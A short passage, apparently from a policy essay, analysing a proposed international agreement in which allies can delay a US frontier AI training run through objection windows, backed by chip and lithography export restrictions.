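Some hold-up would also remain. The US would lose 7 for each month of delay, or 14 over two months, so it might still cut a tariff to avoid a two-month delay. It could weaken this threat by submitting its plan two months before the chips were ready, so that any dispute took place while engineers were preparing the run. All objections to a run would also have to fall within the same sixty days, because eight allies objecting one after another could delay it for sixteen months, more than twice the average lead in Epoch's estimate.

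If the US started the run on day 30 anyway, any founder could report the breach, and the export restrictions would take effect unless all nine agreed to drop them. Some founders might refuse to enforce the restrictions, as Russia and China have done with the sanctions on Iran. The Dutch could still stop their own shipments of lithography machines without going through a committee.
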